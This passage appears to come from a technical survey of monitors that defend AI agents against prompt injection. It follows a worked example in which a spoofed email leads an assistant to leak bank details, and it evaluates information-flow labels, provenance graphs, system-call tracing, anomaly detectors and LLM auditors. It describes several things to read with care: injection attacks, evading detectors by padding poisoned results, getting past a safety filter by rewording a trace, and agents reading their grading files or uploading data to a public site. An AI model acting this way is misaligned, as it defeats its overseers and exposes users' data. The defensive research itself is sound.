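Zhang's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are inconsistent. Zhang reports that the eight most common patterns cover only 27% of attacks and that entropy is 2.81 bits. If the first figure is right, every other pattern has a share below 3.4%, which puts entropy above 3.5 bits, so the two figures cannot describe the same distribution. The published breakdown of 135 attacks on this model doesn't settle which one is wrong. It has seven clusters of six to nine attacks each, plus 81 attacks that fit no cluster. The seven clusters alone match the 2.81 bits, but eight rules could cover them completely. If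 the 81 others count as separate patterns, entropy is about 5.9 bits and the ceiling is 41%. The breakdown also includes only attacks that the monitor missed, whereas the ceiling is supposed to apply to all attacks.

Zhang's retraining experiment doesn't fit the explanation well either, because new rules derived from attacks on Gemini caught no more than the old ones. A ceiling of 27% can't explain a result that stayed at 6%, so the method of deriving or filtering the rules seems a more likely cause. Another possible explanation for the correlation is that the original rules, which came from GPT-4o-mini, work less well on models that behave differently from it.

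The best reply to Zhang, however, is that one rule can catch many patterns, not just one as Zhang assumes. The rule for Dana's assistant describes an outcome and the permission it requires, without listing the steps that lead to it. It applies whether the assistant opens one file or ten, and whether the bank details come from the records agent or from a spreadsheet. Any sequence that ends in the same unauthorised transfer breaks the rule, and the monitor can flag it provided that it observes the transfer and recognises the data.

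Zhang's argument still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to think of each kind of outcome that the rules should cover. In STAC, 136 of the 483 chains ended in actions that none of the five general rules covered, such as changes to spam filters or calendars. An attacker who knew the rules could aim for those actions. Broader rules would cover some of them but would also flag more harmless runs, and the general rules already flagged 79% of harmless runs in AgentDojo's bank.

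### Judging facts without storing secrets

To apply Dana's rule, the monitor must recognise that the data sent at step 6 are the data received at step 5, but it doesn't need to store anyone's account number. The harness could label the bank details "item 17" and report that the assistant read item 17 from a sensitive source, that Dana approved sending it to the accountant, and that the assistant is about to send it out.

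*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that works this way. It can connect an agent to monitors written in different logics or in ordinary code. For each monitor, it removes the fields that the monitor shouldn't receive, then converts the rest into the facts that the monitor's rules use. A separate component checks the approval credential, and the temporal monitor receives only "approved: true" or "approved: false".

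Ferrando gives an exact condition for when such a reduced view is enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a history τ, and b(τ) the correct decision. For any two possible histories:

if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)

The reduced view must keep enough detail that any two histories that look the same in it require the same decision. If it left out Dana's approval and the recipient, her two runs would look identical at step 6, and no rule could decide both correctly.

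Meeting the condition also depends on the component that supplies the facts. Ferrando ran seven scripted workflows containing six unsafe requests, including one to publish a secret report that the system had wrongly labelled as free of secrets. A temporal monitor that received only the label let that report through, and another addressed to an unapproved destination. A second monitor, which read each report's text and destination but not the history of approvals, caught both but missed two other requests. Together, the two monitors stopped all six unsafe requests and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. The experiment is small and Ferrando wrote the cases, so it shows how the parts depend on each other but not how often such errors occur. The monitor that corrected the false label needed the raw text, so keeping data from a monitor can prevent it from catching such errors.

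Removing details can cause less obvious errors. In another of Ferrando's tests, after the system removed the incident numbers, an approval for one incident let through a report about a different one. Discarding events can also make an old approval seem more recent than it is. This happens when a rule accepts an approval within the last six events and the system filters out routine ones. Dana's ten-minute rule avoids this error by using a clock.

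The monitor also has to distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed transfer. Suppose it blocks step 6 in the harmless twin because Dana's approval has expired. If its rule is that no unapproved request may ever occur, the run has permanently broken that rule, and the monitor will reject the email even after Dana approves it again. Ferrando's alternative is to judge each new request on the relevant history while keeping the failed attempt in the audit log. The monitor should not clear its memory after every block, because that could erase the record of a valid approval or of Dana withdrawing one.

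Labels such as "item 17" are safer in those records than fingerprints computed from the data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief who stole an ordinary fingerprint of one could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and find the match. A randomly chosen label reveals nothing by itself, but the component that assigns it must handle the real bank details. The monitor also has no independent way to detect whether that component attaches the wrong label or accepts the assistant's claim that Dana gave her approval.

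## Following data from its source to its destination

To apply the ten-minute rule to Dana's assistant, a monitor has to recognise that the email in step 6 contains bank details from a protected record. It needs provenance, a record of which source each piece of data came from. Information-flow control is a long-established way to use provenance. The software around the agent labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data move, and checks them when the data are about to leave.

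Each value gets an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the value. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the symbol ⊔ for combining labels. For two values with integrity labels i₁ and i₂ and reader sets S₁ and S₂:

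(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, S₁ ∩ S₂)

The result is trusted only if both values are trusted, and only people who may read both values may read it.

In an office example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya to Alex previewing the quarterly sales, and a separate email to Alex from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Each email's label lists who may read it, and a reply based on both emails may go only to people on both lists. Here that is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send it. The example has no attacker, so the labels also prevent honest mistakes.

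Before a tool call that sends data out, the monitor makes two checks:

- Integrity: the choice of tool and all of its arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality: every recipient is in the reader set of the data, or R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients.

Ordinary code makes both checks, so an injection that fools the model doesn't change their outcome.

### The labels at step 6

In Dana's case, the recipient's address comes from an outside email and the content comes from a confidential record. Suppose that only Dana may read the bank details, and that the sender and recipient of an email may both read it. In the attack, the two parts of the outgoing email combine like this:

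(untrusted, {Dana, attacker}) ⊔ (trusted, {Dana}) = (untrusted, {Dana})

The email fails the integrity check because its label is untrusted, and it fails the confidentiality check because the attacker isn't in {Dana}.

The harmless twin also fails if the monitor checks only where the data came from, because the accountant's address arrived in an outside email too. Two other facts let it pass. Dana's verified request at step 1 adds the accountant to the readers of the bank details for this one transfer, which security engineers call declassification. The company's supplier list confirms the address, so the monitor can take the address from that list and treat it as trusted.

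| | Attack | Twin, from sources alone | Twin, with Dana's approval and the company's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's address | untrusted, {Dana, attacker} | untrusted, {Dana, accountant} | trusted, {Dana, accountant} |
| Bank details | trusted, {Dana} | trusted, {Dana} | trusted, {Dana, accountant} |
| Combined | untrusted, {Dana} | untrusted, {Dana} | trusted, {Dana, accountant} |
| Integrity check | Fails | Fails | Passes |
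| Confidentiality check | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Neither fact is available in the attack, since Dana approved nothing and the attacker's address isn't on the list.

Labels could also expose the false approval at step 4. The assistant based that approval on an outside email, so its message to the records agent should arrive marked as untrusted. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels between agents in this way and keeps them until an explicit release rule applies, so a model cannot remove a label by writing an explanation.

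The table leaves out the label on the decision to send. In both runs, the assistant has read an outside email by step 6. If reading that email makes everything the assistant does afterwards untrusted, the twin fails the integrity check after all, regardless of what Dana approved.

### A model mixes everything it reads

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model reads its whole context at once, so any word it writes may depend on any word it read. Strict tracking therefore gives each output the combined labels of everything in the context. It marks all output as untrusted after the model reads one outside email, and as confidential after the model reads one payroll file. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep.

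Loose tracking labels an output only if it visibly copies a labelled source. It would miss a reworded secret, as in the earlier example of an email to a supplier about warehouse staffing. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes two other ways to lose the link between a source and an output. Outside text can change which tool the agent chooses without appearing in the call. An agent can also save outside text in its memory and use it days later, in a session whose trace contains no sign of the original source.

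### How FIDES keeps labels from spreading

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks labels strictly but limits what the agent's main model reads. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data. A second language model, which has no tools, can read the variable and store its answer in a new variable.

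Suppose Dana asks for her invoice summary. The main model requests the invoices and receives a name such as #emails_0. It sends that name to the second model for summarising, gets back #summary_0, and delivers the summary to Dana. The main model never reads the false instruction, so the instruction doesn't prompt it to open the payroll file. The attacker could still corrupt the summary, because the second model reads the email.

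In some tasks, the main model needs information from hidden data to choose the next step. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and includes this limit in the label. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block free text, since a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Repeated answers can still leak more, such as an account number one digit at a time, so a policy that releases single bits of confidential data should also count them. Costa and colleagues did not include these limited answers in their experiments.

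FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row is a simple average of the four environments.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Strict tracking with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
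| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovers only part of what strict tracking loses. Costa and colleagues call the loss compared with unprotected systems modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 84% to 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, because it handled variables more reliably than GPT-4o. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and no policy of this kind can allow that if outsiders may have written the file.

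The security results are much stronger. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, FIDES without its checks carried out 21, and FIDES with them carried out none. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real breaches. However, the test gave FIDES accurate labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an outsider could write to.

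FIDES also does not guarantee complete secrecy. It controls the data in a call but not what an observer can infer from seeing that the agent made it. If the assistant booked a meeting room only when the payroll file showed a redundancy, anyone who saw the booking would learn of the redundancy. Preventing that would mean banning nearly every visible action after the agent reads something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

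### From FIDES to working products

Microsoft has since added label tracking to its Agent Framework and, as an experiment, to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. GitHub's tool server can now attach labels to the files and issues it returns. The labels are coarse. Content from a public repository is labeled public and untrusted, while content from a private one is labeled private and trusted, so an outsider's text would count as trusted once an employee pasted it into a private repository. Copilot CLI doesn't yet check all of GitHub's tools, or tools from other servers.

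One of Microsoft's example policies allows a message to a group chat if the agent wrote it in a trusted context, or if every member of the chat may already read the content. Otherwise, the user gets a confirmation request that lists the people who would gain access. Under a similar policy for Dana's email, the attack would trigger a request showing an address she didn't recognise. In the twin, the email would go through without one if the assistant had worked from her request and kept the accountant's message in a variable.

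Other researchers have tried to track data through the model more precisely. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Strict tracking is therefore right about most inputs to a single call, but an agent makes many calls, and each unnecessary label can spread to the next call. Sightline measures the model's attention to each input, meaning how heavily the model's internal computation draws on it. A classifier then estimates whether the model used the input or merely read it.

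When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss about 1% of real links, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity check. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold. It isn't guaranteed under attack, because an attacker trying to make a source look unused can write text that doesn't resemble those calls.

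*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, an auditor that examines a trace after the run. It looks for source text that reappears in a later call, including in paraphrase, and stores labels alongside the agent's memory. If it finds none, it checks whether the agent would still have made the call with the source removed or replaced by something neutral. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real links found with the share of alarms that are correct. A baseline named after FIDES scored 0.522.

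That comparison is unfair to FIDES. The baseline looks for known paths from one tool to another and misses an attack in which a poisoned search result makes the agent send its data to an outside site. As Costa and colleagues describe it, FIDES would either hide the search result or treat the agent's next call as untrusted and block it. The baseline's failure with memory points to a more serious gap, because a label is useless if the software discards it at the end of a session.

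NeuroTaint's removal test also shows whether an input influenced an action, not whether the action was permitted. Dana's assistant would not have sent the bank details without the attacker's email, but it would also have had no address to send them to without the accountant's email. Removing either email would therefore make step 6 disappear from the twin.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps strict labels but adds a separate language model that compares the labelled records with the outgoing text and decides whether the text reveals anything from them. This could catch the warehouse email while letting through a harmless message that the assistant wrote after opening the payroll file.

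### Provenance for each argument in Agent-Sentry

A single label for a whole email does not show whether its recipient and body came from different sources. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records provenance for each argument of each tool call: its value, the earlier steps it came from, and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. These records form a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls, and whose arrows show where each argument came from. For step 6, one arrow would run from the outside email to the recipient field and another from the records agent's reply to the body.

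Agent-Sentry learns what normal graphs look like from earlier runs, then puts each proposed action through up to three layers:

1. A classifier examines the shape of the graph, such as how many sensitive arguments come from untrusted sources, without interpreting the text. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious, allows it below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards, and passes anything in between to the next layer. Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version that replaces the classifier with rules.
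2. A list holds recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. The layer allows the action if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares whatever is left with the user's request.

The second layer improves on a plain list of approved addresses. In AgentDojo's office, some users want to email Lily White, while some attacks try to make the agent email her. A plain list must either include her address and let the attack through or leave it out and block real work. Agent-Sentry also checks where the address came from in this run. If it came from an untrusted source, the third layer looks for a request to email her.

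Dana's two runs would probably both reach the third layer. Their graphs are identical because in both, the recipient's address comes from an outside email and doesn't appear in her request. Only the request distinguishes them. But the language model is instructed to treat values that come from instructions inside an email as suspicious, and that includes an accountant's "please send the details to this address."

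| How Sequeira and Iqbal tested it | Classifier: harmless runs allowed | Classifier: attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, on runs kept back for testing | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting only on their own benchmark | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on runs kept back for testing | 69.1% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
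| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted and tested on the same runs | Not tested | Not tested | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures for AgentDojo and the newer benchmark AgentDyn, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, come from the last row. The third row is a better guide to new cases. In that row, Agent-Sentry blocked more than nine attacks in ten, but it also stopped between 13% and 31% of harmless runs. The two benchmarks supplied only 126 harmless runs across seven agents, which is very little to learn from. Sequeira and Iqbal also argue that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because their users leave details such as the account number entirely to an outside document. Dana does the same with the accountant's address, so this objection may not apply to her case.

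Sequeira and Iqbal conclude that Agent-Sentry blocks more attacks and allows more harmless runs than Progent, which enforces written rules about tool use, but only the last row of their results supports this. On runs kept back for testing, Agent-Sentry's rule-based version blocked more attacks than Progent (93.2% against 88.4%) but allowed fewer harmless runs (87.1% against 93.7%). CaMeL, which strictly separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs.

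Two weaknesses could matter more than these percentages. In the rule-based version, an action that matches none of the rules passes by default, although Sequeira and Iqbal write elsewhere that unfamiliar cases go to the language model. The provenance also comes from the agent's own model, which reports where it got each argument. If the email has led Dana's assistant to treat the instruction as hers, the assistant may report her request as the source of the address. Agent-Sentry looks for the value in the original texts and would find this address in the email, but a value that the model reworded would be harder to trace. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place could also pass.

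### What the agent's trace leaves out

All of these systems depend on a trace of what the agent did, and the smallest event in a trace is usually one tool call. If the agent runs a script, the trace contains the command and whatever the script printed. The script may also start other programs, read files and contact servers without the trace recording it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) gives the example of a script that supposedly refreshes a store of citation data. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then does the expected citation check. The trace shows one command that finished successfully.

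AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls and network traffic from outside the agent. The record covers every process the agent starts, so it would show a program opening the key file and then connecting to the outside server. The record doesn't depend on the agent being honest or understanding what a script does.

Bühler and colleagues use these records for two kinds of analysis. Conformance analysis checks whether the agent did what it should, such as following the guidance that came with its task. It reduces each run to the commands, files and servers the agent used, and how often it used each, so a developer can compare several runs of one task. Safety analysis checks for actions the agent must never take. Its rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges,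 and contacting servers that aren't on an approved list.

For the conformance analysis, the researchers ran 77 tasks three times on each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong. Two of the researchers then inspected AgentSpy's reports on those runs. In 18% of the combinations, the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, most often contacting a service that the task didn't call for. In 7%, it read the files used to grade it, and in 17% it reached the result without using the guidance provided. None of this is exfiltration by itself, but it shows that an agent can pass a task's tests while behaving in ways the tests don't detect.

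In a smaller safety test, Bühler and colleagues took one malicious script from each of five categories and ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that included the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It caught every completed case of data theft, file destruction, denial of service and malware. All four misses involved a backdoor that added an attacker's address to a project's settings inside the permitted workspace. No data would leave the machine until someone later uploaded the project to that address.

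AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, and the five tasks they repeated cover little of the variety of ordinary office work. AgentSpy lets an attack finish inside the virtual machine so that it can record every step. That makes it useful for vetting a script before Dana's company adopts it, but it would not have stopped an email that was already being sent.

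### Encrypted traffic and remote services

AgentSpy relies on evidence about programs, files and servers. If a program reads a private key and then contacts an unknown server, we can reasonably infer theft even if nobody can read the message. But Dana's assistant sends the bank details through the company's usual mail service over an encrypted connection. A network record would show the mail server's address, the time and roughly how much data was sent, but the recipient and contents would be encrypted. An approved-server list would include the mail service, so the connection would raise no alarm in either run.

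A company can route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it for inspection. The proxy would then handle the bank details unencrypted, so it would need protection too. It can inspect only traffic that passes through it, and if the assistant and the mail service both run in a provider's data centre, the email may never cross the company's network. The customer's network monitoring would not have detected the ShadowLeak and ServiceNow attacks for similar reasons.

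Bühler and colleagues mention a case in which the destination was more revealing. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded them to a public text-sharing site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A record of that connection would be good grounds for an alert, although the same upload would have been legitimate if the user had asked for it.

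Even a complete, decrypted network record would not show whether Dana had authorised the transfer. It would contain the recipient's address and the bank details. A company list could confirm that the address belongs to the accountant, but the assistant could send him the details without Dana's approval. Dana gave her approval in the request she made at step 1, before anything left the company.

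## Learned detectors, LLM auditors and planted credentials

The monitors in the last two sections depend on something a person has written down, such as a rule about approvals or a label on the payroll file. Anomaly detection instead builds a model of normal behaviour from records of earlier runs and flags new runs that don't fit it. This can catch an attack that nobody wrote a rule for, but it measures only how far a run differs from earlier ones, which doesn't establish whether Dana authorised it.

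If Dana's assistant has summarised invoices every week for a year without opening the payroll file, a detector trained on those runs would flag step 3 of the attack. It would also flag step 3 of the harmless twin, where Dana asks for something new that she is entitled to request.

Now suppose the company sends updated bank details to its accountant every month, and the attacker's email arrives when the next transfer is due. The spoofed request produces a run like the previous monthly transfers, so the detector doesn't flag it. More training data wouldn't solve either problem, because the attack and the twin contain the same calls.

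### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, October 2025) describes an early system of this kind. TraceAegis learns from tool calls and responses recorded at a gateway, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department.

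TraceAegis first gives every tool a level in a hierarchy. It starts from the tool's earliest position in any normal run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. If orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in some runs and after it in others, the two departments end up on the same level. TraceAegis then splits each run into units that follow a single path down the hierarchy. A run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress is split into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

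Next, a language model turns the units into behavioural rules. It might extract "knee pain → orthopaedics" from one unit and "arm pain → orthopaedics" from another. Because both use the same sequence of tools, it merges them into one rule that accepts either symptom.

TraceAegis puts each new run through two checks. The structural check flags any unit whose sequence of tools hasn't appeared before. If it flags nothing, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the structural check but fail the second.

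Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from this agent and another that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain a new sequence of calls, and the other half a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language model judging the traces without it. F1 is the same 0-to-1 score that Cai and colleagues used for NeuroTaint.

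| Agent and language model | F1, model alone | F1, TraceAegis | New sequences caught, of 150 | Familiar sequences caught, of 150 | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 141 | 148 | 3% |
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 142 | 149 | 8% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 143 | 137 | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 150 | 130 | 7% |
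| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 | 150 | 130 | 6% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 0.512 | 0.739 | 150 | 64 | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test that included 300 harmless traces. TraceAegis improved every model, but with the smallest one it flagged from a fifth to a third or more of the harmless traces.

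When Liu and colleagues removed the hierarchy, the rules mixed several departments' symptoms together, and F1 with GPT-OSS-120B on the hospital agent fell to 0.499. The model achieved 0.865 with no rules at all.

The TraceAegis paper also describes a test at a technology company, on an agent that follows five fixed stages to look for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, including one that moved the final report ahead of the runtime check. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test.

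All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, which makes normal behaviour easy to learn. Dana's assistant does whatever she asks that day, so its normal runs would vary much more. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so if the training records included an attack, its sequence of calls would count as normal from then on. Since gateway records don't include Dana's request, TraceAegis can't distinguish her two runs.

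### What later studies found

A common measure in the later work is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that read only metadata (the tool's name, a fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the response) with detectors that read the arguments and responses themselves. On tasks absent from the training data, the metadata detectors had an AUROC of about 0.64, while the content detectors had at least 0.89 and the best reached 0.975. According to Zavrak, this is because attacks mostly change what the calls contain and leave their structure normal, as in Dana's case.

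The same study found that a common way of testing inflates detectors' scores. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it had learned which tools go with which task. The content scores may also be inflated, because every attacked session in the main dataset involved one language model, while eight models produced the harmless ones. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising that one model's style.

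In October, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations, including that of TraceAegis, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They note that about half of TraceAegis's test traces were anomalies, far more than an ordinary office would see, and that Liu and colleagues did not test it on new tasks, new tools or a second benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues then ran such tests on simpler detectors of their own and a reimplementation of a published one. They did not run TraceAegis, so their results are a warning about learned detectors in general and don't measure its performance.

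Five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic traces, scored between 0.47 and 0.52 when tested on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. One of them, which only weighs the words in a trace, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. It had learned accidental patterns in how a language model wrote the data, such as the token "2026", which appears in 74% of the harmless training traces and under 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, because a search for five fixed phrases from its attacks separates attacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly.

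A detector that reads the sequence of tool names also did worse on new tools. It scored 0.936 when every tool was familiar and 0.674 when Abbasi and colleagues hid all the names. A cruder detector that never used the names scored 0.830 throughout. Hiding some names at random during training raised the sequence detector's worst score to 0.794. Dana's company would face this problem whenever it gave the assistant a new tool.

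An attacker can also exploit what a detector has learned. Several of these detectors treated short tool results as a sign of attack. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each poisoned result, one detector caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%, and another caught none. They changed only the recorded text, so they don't know whether the padded injections would still have fooled an agent.

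### Suspicious traces that are harmless

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) includes 1,500 traces that look like attacks but aren't. In one, a user at an oil company asks her agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. The thread includes a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the outgoing summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. In a real attack from the same benchmark, a customer asks about a loan, and a tool that looks up fees returns a false policy with an instruction to send sensitive information to a "security audit" address. The agent adds that address as a payment beneficiary.

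The wording alone is unreliable here, and the user's request and contact list are more useful. The oil company's recipients are colleagues the user named, while the bank customer never asked to add anyone and the address belongs to an unfamiliar domain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check the quality of their data, and it approved only 6 of the 1,500 suspicious-looking traces. They conclude that these traces misled the model.

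Pinjari and Saint-Germain's later detector, described in *DriftNet* (2026), therefore takes as input whether an action's recipient is among the user's known contacts. It flagged only 2.9% of the suspicious-looking harmless traces, and its overall F1 was 0.983. But those figures come from AgentDrift alone, and when Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the design and moved it to AgentDojo, their version's AUROC was 0.481.

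A contact list would also help Dana less than it would help the user at the oil company. In AgentDrift's suspicious-looking traces, every recipient belongs to the user's own organisation, so an outside address is a reliable warning. Dana's accountant works outside the company, and finding him in her contacts wouldn't show that she had approved this transfer.

### Inexpensive rules and an LLM auditor

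A language model can read Dana's request and compare it with what the assistant is about to do, but calling one before every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) proposes a two-stage monitor that calls the model only when a simpler program triggers the call.

The simpler program, called the gate, applies two kinds of rule. Some check only the pending action, such as whether a shell command matches a certain pattern. Others also check earlier events, much like the temporal-logic rule for Dana's assistant, and can catch an outbound transfer after a sensitive read. When a rule fires, the action waits while an LLM auditor reads the preceding trace and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict, or three suspicious ones in the same trace, the monitor flags the agent, blocks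 the pending action and shuts the agent down.

A third language model improves the rules and the auditor's instructions from examples of past mistakes. It starts with one broad rule and a generic prompt, and the system keeps a revision only if it raises this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ · C / C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, and FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged. C is the average number of audit tokens used per run, C₀ is the starting version's average, and λ sets the weight given to token use. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.1, so eliminating all audit tokens would raise J only as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in TPR. Over five rounds on 80 runs, J rose from 0.325 to 0.829.

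The monitor was tested on two simulated groups of agents. In the first, an outside attacker tries to talk the agents into revealing the key to a password vault. In the second, a compromised agent persuades another agent to run a command that destroys a data store, presenting it as routine maintenance. Each group had ten attack runs and ten harmless runs.

| Simulated system | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Tokens per run, every action audited | Tokens per run, with the gate | Saving |
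|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault key | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 72,200 | 13,100 | 82% |
| Data store | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 27,300 | 3,800 | 86% |

The monitor caught all 20 attacks just before the harmful action and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, but the sample is very small. The true detection rate could be as low as about 86%, and the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. These limits apply only to more runs of the same two scenarios, since ten attempts at the same vault key are closer to one attack repeated than to ten different kinds.

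The harmless runs were also easy. The gate fired on them once in the first system and never in the second, which accounted for most of the saving. Zhang and colleagues propose adding harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations in future work. Dana's twin is such a run, and it would trigger the gate every time.

### A harder test of the two-stage monitor

OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks, better shows how the monitor performs on varied behaviour. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs from four models and kept only those where two separate labels agreed on whether the agent had done harm, which removed the ambiguous cases. The test set had 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs.

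| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate and auditor before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate and auditor after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned monitor used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed more attacks. Its false-alarm rate was 5.9% here but 24.2% on a separate validation set of 33 harmless runs. Many of the extra alarms came from runs that received three "suspicious" verdicts but no "malicious" one.

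The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate never sent the decisive action to the auditor. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log identified only by a number, so the gate had no information about which button the agent had pressed. In the other five runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

The detection figure also depends on how the test counted refusals. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the provider's safety filters sometimes refused to process a trace because it contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection. That is a sensible precaution in use, but 14 of the tuned monitor's 59 detections rested on a refusal alone. Without them, its detection rate could fall to 55.6%. In one case, the filter refused a trace of a task to take screenshots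 "silently", but accepted it once Zhang and colleagues removed that word.

### What the auditor needs to know

In both of Dana's runs, step 6 triggers the rule about outbound transfers after a sensitive read. The table shows what the auditor would learn from each further piece of information.

| Information | Attack | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| The pending call | Bank details to an outside address | The same |
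| The assistant's message at step 4 | Claims that Dana approved | The same |
| The email at step 2, with its sender | An outsider's instruction in Dana's name | An invoice and an address from the accountant |
| Dana's request at step 1 | Summarise the invoices | Summarise the invoices and send the details to the accountant |
| The company's supplier list | Address not listed | Address listed as the accountant's |

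The auditor can tell the two runs apart by Dana's request, but it still needs the supplier list. If Dana had asked for the transfer and an attacker posing as the accountant had then written to the assistant, her request would seem to justify sending the details to the attacker.

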